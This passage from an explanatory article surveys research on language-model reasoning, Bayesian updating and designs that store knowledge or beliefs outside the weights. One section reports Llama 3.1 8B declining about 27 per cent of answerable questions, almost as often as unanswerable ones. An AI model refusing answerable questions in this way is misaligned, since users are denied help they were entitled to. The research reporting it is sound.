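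The strongest evidence against a fixed limit comes from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026). On questions like the one about Tesla, GPT-4 scored 9.7 per cent and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 per cent. On three-step questions, they scored 3.9 and 34 per cent. Greenblatt chose facts that were unlikely to have appeared together and questions that a model would rarely guess correctly. Gemini 3 Pro did better when the prompt ended with the numbers from 1 to 300, scoring 46 per cent on two-step questions without them. The numbers contain no information about the question but give the model more positions at which to compute. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't officially be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong, though there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected.

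No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. The newest models may well manage longer chains, since Gemini 3 Pro dates from late 2025 and GPT-6 Astra can already solve hard competition problems without writing any steps. Models improved from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro without being given a separate store of facts, which is evidence against the view that they need one for this kind of reasoning.

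### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule gives the standard for changing credences. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, it can take this form:

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

Suppose the odds are even that a shop opens at nine. Its website lists nine, which is four times as likely if the shop opens at nine as if it doesn't, so the odds become four to one. A neighbour then remembers it opening at ten, which is half as likely if it opens at nine, so the odds fall to two to one, a probability of about 67 per cent. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their order doesn't affect the result, because 4 × ½ equals ½ × 4.

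A program that stores the current odds can discard each piece of evidence after using it, but a chatbot normally rereads all the evidence each time, in the order it was given. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested the effect of this order with trial evidence presented over three rounds. When strong evidence came first and weak evidence followed, models became much less likely to convict. The effect of order remained when the prompt told them to update by Bayes' rule, but the models adjusted as intended when the prompt gave them a specific updating formula and its parameters.

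People don't follow Bayes' rule exactly either. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares the answers of people, GPT-4o and Claude with those that Bayes' rule gives when applied to their own stated probabilities. All three deviated significantly, although all were accurate overall according to the study. The models often gave extreme probabilities, which makes the test less informative. In one part of the study, 99.0 per cent of GPT-4o's answers implied that the evidence was impossible under one of the two hypotheses, which makes the other hypothesis certain under Bayes' rule regardless of what the model believed before.

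Training can make models better at updating their beliefs. Linlu Qiu and colleagues, in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, had models infer a traveller's preferences from the flights the traveller chose. They trained the models to imitate a program that applied Bayes' rule, including its uncertain early guesses. The models improved at this task and at related ones, such as recommending hotels. The researchers didn't give the models a place to store the traveller's preferences, so better updating doesn't require an explicit record of credences.

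Better updating also doesn't show that the model contains such a record. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that trained transformers can closely match the correct probabilities in controlled tasks, but points out that this doesn't mean training applies Bayes' rule to the weights. The title of *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) indicates another limit. If a model's starting probabilities are inconsistent with each other, even a perfect method of updating them may lead to bad conclusions.

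### Declining to answer

A failed search of a knowledge base shows that the answer isn't there. A language model can't run such a search on its weights, so it has to learn when to decline to answer.

A 2026 experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on 2,338 answerable questions and 1,031 unanswerable ones, such as requests for opinions or predictions. A probe on the activations at layer 15, just before the model began its reply, distinguished the two kinds with 97.4 per cent accuracy. Yet the model declined only 24.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions and about 27 per cent of the answerable ones, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether a question had an answer.

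The experiment doesn't establish that the model had information about which questions it couldn't answer but didn't use it. The answerable questions came from existing quizzes and the unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so the probe may have detected a difference in style. The experiment also didn't test whether changing the activations would change the refusals. And a reply that discusses an unanswerable question can be useful without being a refusal.

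Hadas Orgad and colleagues found a similar gap for ordinary facts. According to Communications of the ACM, their probes could sometimes recover the right answer from a model's activations when the model lacked confidence in its reply. The patterns changed with how the model encoded the knowledge, so a probe that works on one kind of question may not work on another. In both cases, the activations contain information that would improve the answer, but the model doesn't use it reliably. A database query can't fail in this way because it returns the entry it finds.

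### Whether stated knowledge guides behaviour

Broersen thinks gaps between what a chatbot says and what it does are unavoidable. In a knowledge-based system, different knowledge would lead to different behaviour, but he argues that a chatbot's statements and its other behaviour are only correlated, because both come from texts by people whose own knowledge guides what they do. In his main example, a chatbot can recite the rules of chess perfectly and then make an illegal move, because it learned the rules from books about chess and its moves from records of games.

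Broersen supports this with a thought experiment about a model trained on texts that describe the rules of chess wrongly but report games that follow the real rules. The model would state the false rules but play by the real ones, and it would have no way to detect the conflict. Broersen concludes that no chatbot has a mechanism connecting the rules it states to the moves it plays, and that more training only hides this lack.

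Nobody appears to have run the experiment, and the result Broersen expects wouldn't establish the conclusion. It would show only that training *can* produce a model whose statements don't guide its behaviour. A model trained on consistent texts might learn to use the same internal states for its statements and its behaviour, because that would help it predict both. People can also learn a false grammar rule at school and still speak correctly, but this doesn't mean that what they can state never affects what they do. The chess example also has another explanation, because a player who knows the rules will still make illegal moves after losing track of the pieces.

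The experiments by Slocum and colleagues come close to directly testing whether a model's knowledge affects its behaviour. Models that had learned a false baking temperature from documents also used it when writing code for an oven, which is strong evidence against a complete disconnect between knowledge and behaviour. However, a model used a false law of gravity in calculations but rejected it in criticism, which is evidence of a partial disconnect.

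Broersen concedes in a footnote that a system's instructions can be declarative knowledge on which its behaviour is based. He objects that the model follows them only because it has learned patterns of obedience, but the knowledge still affects its behaviour. He is more persuasive when he answers the objection that people are inconsistent too. When someone points out a contradiction, people usually give reasons and change either their beliefs or their behaviour, whereas a chatbot may apologise and repeat the mistake. GPT-5-mini did something similar when it kept a conclusion and then wrote that the latest message had weakened that conclusion. Qwen3-32B's success with written reasoning suggests that not every chatbot has this fault built in.

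### Mathematical proofs as counterevidence

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that systems built on language models can reason well. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* presents another refutation. An internal Claude model found its central algorithm without human input.

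These results could mean either that reasoning doesn't require an explicit epistemic state, or that it does but people can supply one from outside the model.

OpenAI's two results came with computer-checked proofs. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* says that the proof of the refutation was in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A Lean proof has all four of the properties that critics say language models lack. Each step is a separate item, the file lasts, anyone can read it, and the program that checks it is separate from the model that wrote it. The Navier–Stokes agents also had to share their progress, presumably as text, code or files, because they had no access to one another's activations.

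A checker can help find a proof as well as confirm it. Google's AlphaProof, an earlier system for olympiad problems, wrote its attempts in Lean and had to try again each time the checker rejected one. If the checker confirms only a finished proof, it makes the result trustworthy but doesn't explain how the model found it. Even then, a model working "without human input" could use written reasoning, which is a kind of explicit state.

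These results disprove the claim that a system can't sustain long, correct reasoning unless its language model contains an explicit record of its beliefs. They don't show that a model could have done the same without an external record. The tests of unwritten reasoning make that unlikely, since even much-improved models combined only a few facts before their accuracy collapsed. For short arguments, Gemini 3 Pro's two-step answers and the training on Bayes' rule support the view that a model can reason correctly without an explicit record of its beliefs.

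Outside help of this kind is harder to arrange for everyday questions, such as when a shop opens, because no formal checker can prove the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who favours combining language models with formal checkers, sees uses for this approach in programming and planning, but it doesn't suit chatbots well, according to the article in Communications of the ACM.

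Mathematics also reduces the need for one of the hardest operations, withdrawing a conclusion when new information arrives. A proof stays valid whatever anyone learns later, unlike the conclusion about Ana, which news about the website can overturn. Results that rest on an unproved assumption are the exception. Fortnow notes that many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version of it, and have now lost that support. Computer scientists can identify these results because the assumption is stated in the papers. A chatbot trained on those papers may also reproduce the assumption, but as the tests of edited facts showed, changing its answers about the hypothesis won't necessarily change its answers about the results that depended on it.

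## Designs that keep knowledge apart from the reasoning that uses it

Changing a fact in a model's weights often leaves the facts that depend on it unchanged, so some researchers try to keep facts out of the weights from the start. They have trained several such models, which test part of Dietterich's proposal for separate modules.

### Why retrieval is only a partial remedy

Models are usually given outside knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. In *CO-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested SmolLM2 360M, a small open model, on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. It answered 25.4 per cent correctly by itself and 52.2 per cent with four short Wikipedia passages in the prompt.

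Retrieval doesn't remove the model's own version of the facts. If someone deletes the document that lists a shop's opening time as nine, the model may still answer "nine" because it learned that in training. So editing the documents doesn't reliably change the model's answers.

### Training a model to look facts up

*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) changes training so that the model learns to look up specific facts instead of memorising them. Researchers now call these models limited memory language models.

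The work starts with the training text. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small set of passages, and the researchers used these to train a cheaper annotator, which then marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact consists of a thing, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. The researchers put all 54.6 million facts into a database. They also inserted a lookup into the text just before each value, so a sentence about Napoleon becomes:

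Napoleon was born on (look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

The model then learns to predict this text one token at a time, as in ordinary training, except that some tokens don't count:

loss = −(sum of log p(token given the earlier text), over the tokens that count)

| Part of the text | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | Yes |
| The marker that starts a lookup | Yes |
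| "Napoleon", "birth date" and the markers around them | Yes |
| The date from the database | No |
| The marker that ends the lookup | No |
| The date in the original sentence | Yes |

The original date still counts, but the same date now appears in the text just before it, so the model can predict it by copying. This training therefore rewards the model for producing the right question and using the answer, whereas ordinary training rewards it for having memorised the date.

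When the finished model reaches "Napoleon was born on", it should produce the marker that starts a lookup and then write its query. The software pauses the model and compares the query with the database entries, using a separate small model that can match "date of birth" to "birth date". The software then inserts the value from the closest entry, and the model continues. If no entry is close enough, the software inserts the word "unknown", which explicitly records that the database has no answer. The researchers didn't train the models to respond to this word.

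Zhao and colleagues trained four models with between 124 and 382 million weights, and four ordinary models of the same designs on the same articles. The lookup models predicted text better, with perplexity 1.98 points lower on average. The largest pair gave these results:

| Model with 382 million weights | Facts in its biographies that a source supported | Statements completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
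| Ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| Lookup training | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Lookup training, database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

Llama 2 7B, which is about 18 times larger, scored 34.0 per cent on the biographies. While the lookup models wrote biographies, the researchers raised the probability of lookup markers and forced a lookup in each statement, so these models' scores are better evidence of what the database contributes than of how well a model decides when to consult it.

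With the database switched off, the model did worse than the ordinary model on both tests, so the training had kept many facts out of the weights. It still completed 38.5 per cent of the statements correctly. Some of those were probably lucky guesses, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some factual knowledge remained in the weights.

The lookups also make errors easier to trace. In one sample biography, the largest model looked up the year the footballer Ko Itakura joined a club. The database returned the club's name, "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model wrote "2013". Anyone reading the lookups can see that the year didn't come from the database.

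### Deleting an entry

To test deletion, Zhao and colleagues used a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They adapted the model Llama 3.2 1B to use lookups and put the facts about the authors in its database. Then they deleted the entries for 5 per cent of the authors.

Deleting the information about the authors required no further training. On questions about them, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model from one that had never learned about them, and its performance on everything else stayed the same. A leading method that removes knowledge by further training made the model worse at other questions.

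This result is much cleaner than model editing has achieved, but the test was favourable. The authors were invented, so Llama's weights held no earlier knowledge of them. If someone deleted Napoleon's birth date from the same database, the adapted model might well still produce it from its original training. Only the models trained to use lookups from the start avoid this problem, and the deletion test didn't include them.

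Deletion also removes only the entry itself. Suppose the database holds "the shop opens at nine" and "Ana starts at nine", and the second depends on the first. If the opening time were deleted, Doyle's program would withdraw Ana's starting time too, but this database would keep it because it doesn't record the dependence. It also doesn't record how confident anyone should be in an entry. Some AI agents keep belief records that are meant to fill these gaps.

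### Queries that nobody can read

Written queries take up tokens and require each fact to fit the pattern of a thing, a relation and a value. A design that Feldman and colleagues published in July 2026 removes both restrictions. When the model produces a lookup marker, the software uses the model's activations at that position, which are a list of numbers, as the query. Each database entry pairs a similar list, its key, with a phrase copied from a source document.

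To train the queries, the researchers wrote a question for each fact, such as "When was Napoleon born?", using smaller models that had learned the task from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training pushes the activations at the lookup, f, towards the model's activations at the end of the matching question, q, and away from those for other questions. It does this by raising the score

e^(f·q/τ) / (e^(f·q₁/τ) + e^(f·q₂/τ) + e^(f·q₃/τ) + …)

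where the bottom line includes every question in the current batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the score separates good matches from bad ones.

The new design did considerably better. In a model with 360 million weights, perplexity on simple encyclopedia articles fell from 14.0 with ordinary training to 10.5. These figures leave out the decision about when to look something up, but including it did not change the ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the score rose from 0.3 to 21.2 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for an improved version of the earlier design. A version trained on more web text scored 21.7 per cent, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison with those two models favours the small model, because it can look facts up and SimpleQA is meant to measure what models know without doing so.

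Switching off the database cut the SimpleQA score from 21.2 to 0.7 per cent, so nearly all the correct answers depended on it. The model also seldom failed to use what it retrieved. Feldman and colleagues checked 100 questions about obscure subjects, and the web-trained model got 45 wrong. In 32 of these cases the lookup returned the wrong information, and in 12 the model never queried the right fact. It retrieved the answer but failed to use it in only one case. These results largely meet Brian Smith's condition that stored statements should cause the behaviour that shows the knowledge.

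The drawback is that nobody can read the model's queries, because only the replies are in plain language. When the model was asked who wrote *Rage*, it retrieved Bob Woodward, who did write a book with that title, but the test's expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. If the query had been written out, a reader could have checked which *Rage* it referred to. Feldman and colleagues also trained a version that wrote out its queries, but it took 13 times as long to form each one and scored 7.5 per cent on SimpleQA, compared with 21.7 per cent for the version with unreadable queries.

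The entries are less explicit too. In the earlier database, an entry for Napoleon's birthday is a complete statement, but in the new one the readable part might be only "August 15, 1769", and a reader would have to follow the link to the source document to find out what happened on that date. The same fact can also appear in many entries, because the database takes phrases from every document that mentions it, so deleting the fact would mean finding them all.

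This design makes the database easier to change than the model. Feldman and colleagues enlarged the database from 240 million entries to 2.2 billion without retraining the model, which greatly improved its predictions of web text and hardly affected its predictions of encyclopedia articles. But the database's keys are the model's own activations, so a different model couldn't use them. Further training of the same model might also make the keys out of date, a problem the researchers leave for future work.

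### Memory in dedicated weights

Other designs separate knowledge from the rest of the model but store it as weights. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, 2026) combines a small core model, which processes every text, with a large bank of extra weights. The model uses only a few of these extra weights at a time.

The researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 broad topics, then split each topic into 16 narrower ones and repeated the split twice, giving four levels in all. In the main experiments, each topic at the top three levels had its own block of weights. Given a question, software finds the closest topic at each of these levels and adds the three matching blocks to the core model's feed-forward layers. In the smallest model, the three blocks together add 336 neurons to each layer, or 336 key-value pairs in Geva and colleagues'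 terms. Each block is trained only on documents about its topic, so unrelated text is less likely to overwrite the knowledge stored in it.

A model with a core of 160 million weights scored 34.1 per cent on tests of specific knowledge, and 40.3 per cent when it fetched 18 million more weights from a bank of 4.6 billion. Using the same 18 million extra weights for every topic raised the score to only 35.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from choosing weights by topic. The gain was largest for rare facts. For the least mentioned chemical elements, a larger core model gave the correct atomic number 17 per cent of the time without the bank and 83 per cent with it.

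Blocking part of the bank also removes knowledge. When the researchers blocked the one-sixteenth of the bank that best matched questions about atomic numbers, a medium-sized model's accuracy on those questions fell from 70 to 20 per cent. But that portion has about 800 million weights, which must hold far more than the periodic table. The method can remove a subject, but the study doesn't show how to remove a single fact.

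DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has a design that looks up shorter pieces of text. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, call it Engram. At each position, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens, such as the end of "Princess of Wales", and uses a fixed formula to find lists of numbers for them in large tables. The model then decides how much of the result to use:

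α = 1 / (1 + e^(−h·k/√d))

h′ = h + αv

h is the vector of the model's d activations at that position, and k and v are both computed from the entries Engram retrieves from its tables. The real design also rescales h and k and adds a small smoothing step. α is close to 1 when the retrieved information fits the context, so the model adds most of v to its activations, and close to 0 when it doesn't.

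Cheng and colleagues compared two models with 26.7 billion weights each, trained on the same text with the same amount of computation per token. Both were mixtures of experts, which have many alternative feed-forward blocks and use only a few for each token. In one model, the researchers replaced some of these blocks with 5.7 billion weights of Engram memory.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
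|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Facts about less famous subjects (PopQA) | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| School and professional subjects (MMLU) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3% | 30.7% |

Surprisingly, the Engram memory improved scores on reasoning more than on factual recall, probably because it frees up layers. Without a lookup, a model uses its first several layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person rather than a country or a title. Engram lets the model do this sooner, which leaves more layers for the rest of the problem. The Engram model's activations at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it. The extra layers should help with two-step questions, which models often fail because they reach the first answer in too late a layer to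 use it.

When the memory was switched off after training, the model kept only 29 to 44 per cent of its original scores on factual tests, but 81 to 93 per cent on reading comprehension, where the answers are in the text. Knowledge and skill seem to be stored partly in different places. The test is rough because the model had never run without its memory, which may account for some of the drop. For this reason Cheng and colleagues emphasise only these two kinds of test, which gave the clearest results.

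Nobody can read a block or a table entry in these designs as a statement. Feldman and colleagues make this criticism of learned memories in general, and cite Engram as an example. The knowledge in these designs is separate from the reasoning but not explicit, like the stores of numbers that Gao and colleagues describe.

| Design | What one entry holds | Can people read it? | What deleting it would remove |
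|---|---|---|---|
| Limited memory models (2025) | A thing, a relation and a value | Yes | One statement |
| Their successor (2026) | A phrase and a numerical key | The phrase, but not the key | One copy of a fact |
| Hierarchical memories | A block of weights for a topic | No | Much of what the model knows about the topic |
| Engram | A list of numbers for short sequences of tokens | No | Part of the memory for every sequence that shares the entry |

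The last row reflects how Engram saves space. There are too many possible sequences to give each its own entry, so unrelated sequences sometimes share one.

### Theories and an inference machine

All these designs store facts or something like them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would instead store theories about how the world works. The main aim is a safe AI that answers questions without having goals of its own, but the design also separates knowledge from reasoning more thoroughly than the others do.

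The design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates theories that could explain the available data and gives each one a probability. The inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is correct. It is stateless, meaning it carries nothing over from one question to the next, so everything that persists is kept in the world model.

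The theories consist of statements about causes and effects, in ordinary or formal language. They also distinguish a claim from the fact that someone made it. If the training data contain the sentence "the shop opens at nine", the system should treat it as something a person wrote and look for an explanation of why they wrote it. The shop may open at nine, or the writer may have used an old website. Training a model only to predict text does not directly require it to make this distinction.

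The system updates its theories by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each theory's starting probability by the probability that the theory gives to the data, then scales the results so that they add up to one. The starting probability halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down, which favours simple theories. To answer a question, the system averages over the theories:

P(answer given question and data) = sum over all theories of P(answer given question and theory) × P(theory given data)

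Suppose there are only two theories about when the shop opens. The first is that it opens at nine every day, and the second is that it opens at nine on weekdays and ten on Saturdays. The second takes two more bits to write down, so it starts out a quarter as probable as the first. Then a customer finds the door locked at half past nine on a Saturday.

| | Nine every day | Ten on Saturdays |
|---|---|---|
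| Probability before the visit | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a locked door under this theory | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The two multiplied together | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Probability after the visit | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Probability that the door is open at the same time next Saturday | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The probability that the shop will be open at half past nine next Saturday is (1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.2), or about 43 per cent. A system that adopted only the likelier theory would answer 20 per cent. Bengio and colleagues think such overconfidence is dangerous when a less likely but still plausible theory predicts serious harm.

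This design could also handle facts that depend on each other. If Ana starts work when the shop opens, the system doesn't need to store her starting time. It works the time out from its theories whenever someone asks, so new evidence about the opening time also changes the answer about Ana.

In practice, the two parts would be less separate. Nobody can list every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues want to train one neural network to generate likely theories and another to approximate the average. The second network could learn from examples generated by the world model. But its weights would then contain much of what the theories imply, and someone who corrected a theory might have to retrain the network before its answers changed. The two parts are kept separate during training, but the finished inference machine could have some of the same problems as an ordinary language model.

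When Bengio and colleagues published the proposal in February 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than leading language models. The proposal's more modest near-term plan was to train an existing language model to suggest explanations and use it to check whether another AI's actions might cause harm.

Proponents' best argument for separating knowledge from reasoning is that describing a system can be much easier than reasoning about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. That network can practise on as many games as the rules allow, without needing more human games.

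### Whether skill can do without knowledge

The main objection to these designs is that much of what people call reasoning skill is itself knowledge. A strong Go player knows the same rules as a beginner, but also recognises thousands of patterns and knows what usually follows from them. A doctor diagnosing chest pain similarly relies on knowing which symptoms tend to occur together. It isn't clear that either could move this knowledge into a database and still reason well. Even with a database, the doctor would have to know what to look up.

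Some of the evidence supports the objection. Background knowledge helped Detkov and colleagues' models reason even when the prompt contained all the necessary facts. Cheng and colleagues tried different ways of dividing the weights a model doesn't use for a given token between memory and experts, and got the best results when memory received 20 to 25 per cent. Giving memory much more made predictions worse, because lookups couldn't replace computation.

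The designs mostly avoid the problem by moving only some knowledge out of the weights. Zhao and colleagues want the weights to keep common knowledge, such as that Napoleon had a mother and was born at some time and place, and the database to hold the details, such as his mother's name and his date of birth. This division is sensible because common knowledge is useful in far more situations than Napoleon's birthday is.

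Moving the details out has done little measurable harm so far. On tests of common sense and general understanding, Zhao and colleagues' largest lookup model averaged 37.8 per cent and the ordinary one 37.7. In Feldman and colleagues' study, the lookup model trained on web text averaged 55.1 per cent and the ordinary one 55.0, but for models of the same size trained only on Wikipedia, lookup training lowered the score from 41.8 to 40.6 per cent. These are small models that can't reason at length, and random guessing would score 30.7 per cent on the same tests, so the tests might not reveal any harm to more demanding kinds of reasoning.

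Engram is better evidence, because that model was large enough to solve some hard problems and its reasoning improved. But it doesn't show that the rest of the model could reason without the memory, since the two were trained together and the reasoning scores come from using both. Pouransari and colleagues leave improving the core model's reasoning to future work.

Lookups might also help with questions that combine several facts. A limited memory model could look up Tesla's age at death and then the element with that atomic number, instead of finding both in a single pass through its layers. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested this and consider such questions beyond the current scope of their design.

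The results answer the objection for short facts such as names, dates and places. These can move into a store that people can read, with little measurable harm to small models. Knowledge about rarer topics and common phrases can move into dedicated weights, but people can't read those. None of the models trained so far has a readable store for general rules, practical know-how or the causes of things, which the objection is mostly about.

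## Designs that keep an explicit record of beliefs outside the model

Several designs published in September and October 2026 keep a record outside the language model of such details as how likely a claim is and what evidence supports it. A lookup database can hold the claim "the shop opens at nine", but it doesn't store these details. In most of the designs, the model reads the record before it acts, and in some it also proposes changes.

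### A probability for every possible state

An AI agent usually receives a growing log of what it has done and seen. Two logs can support the same conclusion but differ in order or wording, and a model may act differently on each. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) replaces the log with a list of the possible states of the world and a probability for each. A short program updates the list, and the model receives only the list and a fixed description of the task.

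The program updates the list in two steps. The first allows for changes in the world, and the second for what the agent has just observed:

b*(s′) = sum over all states s of T(s′ given s and the action) × b(s)

b′(s′) = Z(observation given s′ and the action) × b*(s′) / (sum of the same product over all states)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T is the chance that the world moves from s to s′, and Z is the chance of the observation if s′ is the true state.

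Suppose someone's keys are equally likely to be in a drawer or a bag, and searching the right place finds them 80 per cent of the time. A search of the drawer fails. Searching doesn't move the keys, so the first step leaves both probabilities at one half.

| | Drawer | Bag |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the search | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a search of the drawer fails | 0.2 | 1 |
| The two multiplied together | 0.1 | 0.5 |
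| Probability after the search | 1/6 | 5/6 |

The first step matters if the keys can move. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a housemate then moves them from the bag to the drawer, the probability that they are in the drawer rises from 1/6 to 1/6 + (0.1 × 5/6) = 1/4. An earlier version of the engine left this step out by mistake and would have kept the probability at 1/6.

If the engine's figures for T and Z are right, the list keeps everything in the log that matters for choosing the best action. This is a standard result in planning theory, but it doesn't guarantee that the language model will choose that action.

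### The comparison with a belief in prose

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the engine on the Tiger problem, a standard puzzle for planning programs. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and produces a sound, which comes from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. It is better to wait for a second sound, because opening a door after one sound loses 6.5 points on average, while opening it after two sounds that agree gains about 6.7.

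GPT-4o played 40 games in each of three ways, apparently with one sound already available at the start.

| What the model saw | Games won | Average number of times it listened again | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest sound | 32 | 0 | −12.0 |
| Its own belief, written in prose | 32 | 0 | −12.0 |
| The engine's probabilities | 38 | 1.45 | 3.1 |

The model did no better with a prose belief than with no belief, whereas the engine's probabilities led it to listen again. But the same version of the engine won only 21 of 25 games (84 per cent) in a separate run, so its real advantage may be smaller.

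The comparison also changed two things at once. The engine supplied numbers instead of prose, and it updated the belief itself, whereas GPT-4o had to update the prose version. The prose belief scored exactly as a constant fifty-fifty would, and the researchers also recorded fifty-fifty when they found no usable numbers in the text. They planned a test that would have put the engine's own probabilities into prose, but they didn't run it. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o was bad at keeping its own belief in this game, but it doesn't show that prose is a bad way to present one.

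The second task was an attack on a simulated network of six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, giving 64 possible states. The prose version scored 7.9 on average, the engine −2.8 and the version with no belief −5.4, but the uncertainty was too large to rank them. The prose belief was also closer to the truth than the engine's, with a Brier score of 0.78 against 0.91 (the score adds up squared errors, so lower is better). No method can beat Bayes' rule on average when both have the same evidence and Bayes' rule is applied to the right model of the world. The difference must therefore come from chance, from the evidence each agent chose to gather, or from a mismatch between the engine's figures and the simulated network.

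The paper's abstract reports improvements on both tasks over six alternatives. The researchers ran only two of the six because of the cost, and scores on the second task did not clearly improve.

### Rules that an agent can lose

Someone has to give the Belief-State Engine its figures for how the world behaves. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns how the world behaves for itself and stores what it learns as rules of the form "if condition C holds, action A has result Y". In a simulated household, for example, the agent learned that putting an object in the fridge cools the object only if the agent is holding it and standing at the open fridge.

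A new rule doesn't influence what the agent does until it has enough support. In most of the tests, it needed support from at least two separate episodes and two different sets of objects, and the event that prompted it was not enough. If a counterexample appears, the software first narrows the rule to the cases its remaining evidence still supports. A rule with too little evidence left loses its influence but can regain it, and the software retires a rule when repeated counterexamples leave it with no support. As in Doyle's program, a belief is kept only while the reasons for it hold. EvoBelief also doesn't count a success as new evidence for a rule if the agent succeeded by following that rule.

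The agent formed the fridge rule while handling bread, confirmed it with lettuce, and used it three tasks later to cool a mug. A version without learned rules tried to cool the mug from across the kitchen, received feedback that nothing had happened, and never recovered from the error.

The table shows the share of 134 household tasks completed in the ALFWorld benchmark. WorldEvolver is a rival system that learns from past events but doesn't require new evidence before it uses a lesson. "With memory" means the acting model could also see records of earlier episodes.

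| Model and setting | No learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 35.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.8% | 61.9% | 76.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with memory | 57.5% | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with memory | 55.2% | 72.4% | 76.9% |

EvoBelief also did best in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. But when both systems had memory, its lead over WorldEvolver was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons, the household tasks with Haiku. Records of past events apparently provide much of the same benefit as the rules.

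The clearest test of belief revision used a grid of two rooms with a locked door. After 20 episodes, a different key began to open the door, without any announcement. In one run, EvoBelief's working rule about the blue key failed in episodes 21 and 22, and EvoBelief downgraded it. By episode 26, an experiment had confirmed a new rule about the green key. On test runs fixed in advance, EvoBelief completed 69.6 per cent of episodes, compared with 1.3 per cent for the version without learned rules.

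The researchers designed these rooms to contradict what a language model would predict, which helps explain the 1.3 per cent. The rules account for only part of the gain, and much of it came from trying things out. When EvoBelief ran its experiments and learned its rules but never carried out a plan based on them, it still completed 57.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 69.6 per cent for the full system on the same runs. Requiring independent evidence made no clear difference, as the agent completed 68.3 per cent without it. Wang and colleagues point out that nothing in this world happens by chance, so one observation is usually enough.

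EvoBelief can also discover numerical laws. In one simulated laboratory, it had to work out how a crystal's properties determined the frequency at which a reactor would start. It tested each candidate law by predicting the result for a new crystal before trying that crystal. It completed 17 of 24 tasks, while three other agents completed none.

### Recording what is true now and what is missing

EvoBelief's rules describe how the world works in general, while *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the current situation. In its system, Progression of States (PoS), the language model writes a record of the objects that matter to the task, their states and their relations, with a confidence and a source for each state and relation. The record also lists what the agent still has to find out and do.

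After each action, the model drafts an update. In a separate step, the same model checks the update for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for conflicts with what the agent has seen. The software also checks for "belief trapping", in which the agent keeps acting without making progress. It distinguishes an agent that is repeating the same actions from one whose beliefs have stopped changing, or have changed only in ways that don't help, and gives different instructions in each case.

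PoS scored higher than five other methods on all four benchmarks with each of three recent models. These are the results for the weakest of the three, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus:

| Method | Household tasks | Long office-style tasks | Finding software faults | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log of events | 62.7% | 43.6% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
| Best of the other methods | 72.4% | 52.6% | 28.2% | 41.9% |
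| PoS | 88.8% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| PoS without the consistency check | 73.9% | 44.6% | 31.1% | 44.5% |
| PoS without recovery from trapping | 73.1% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 42.4% |

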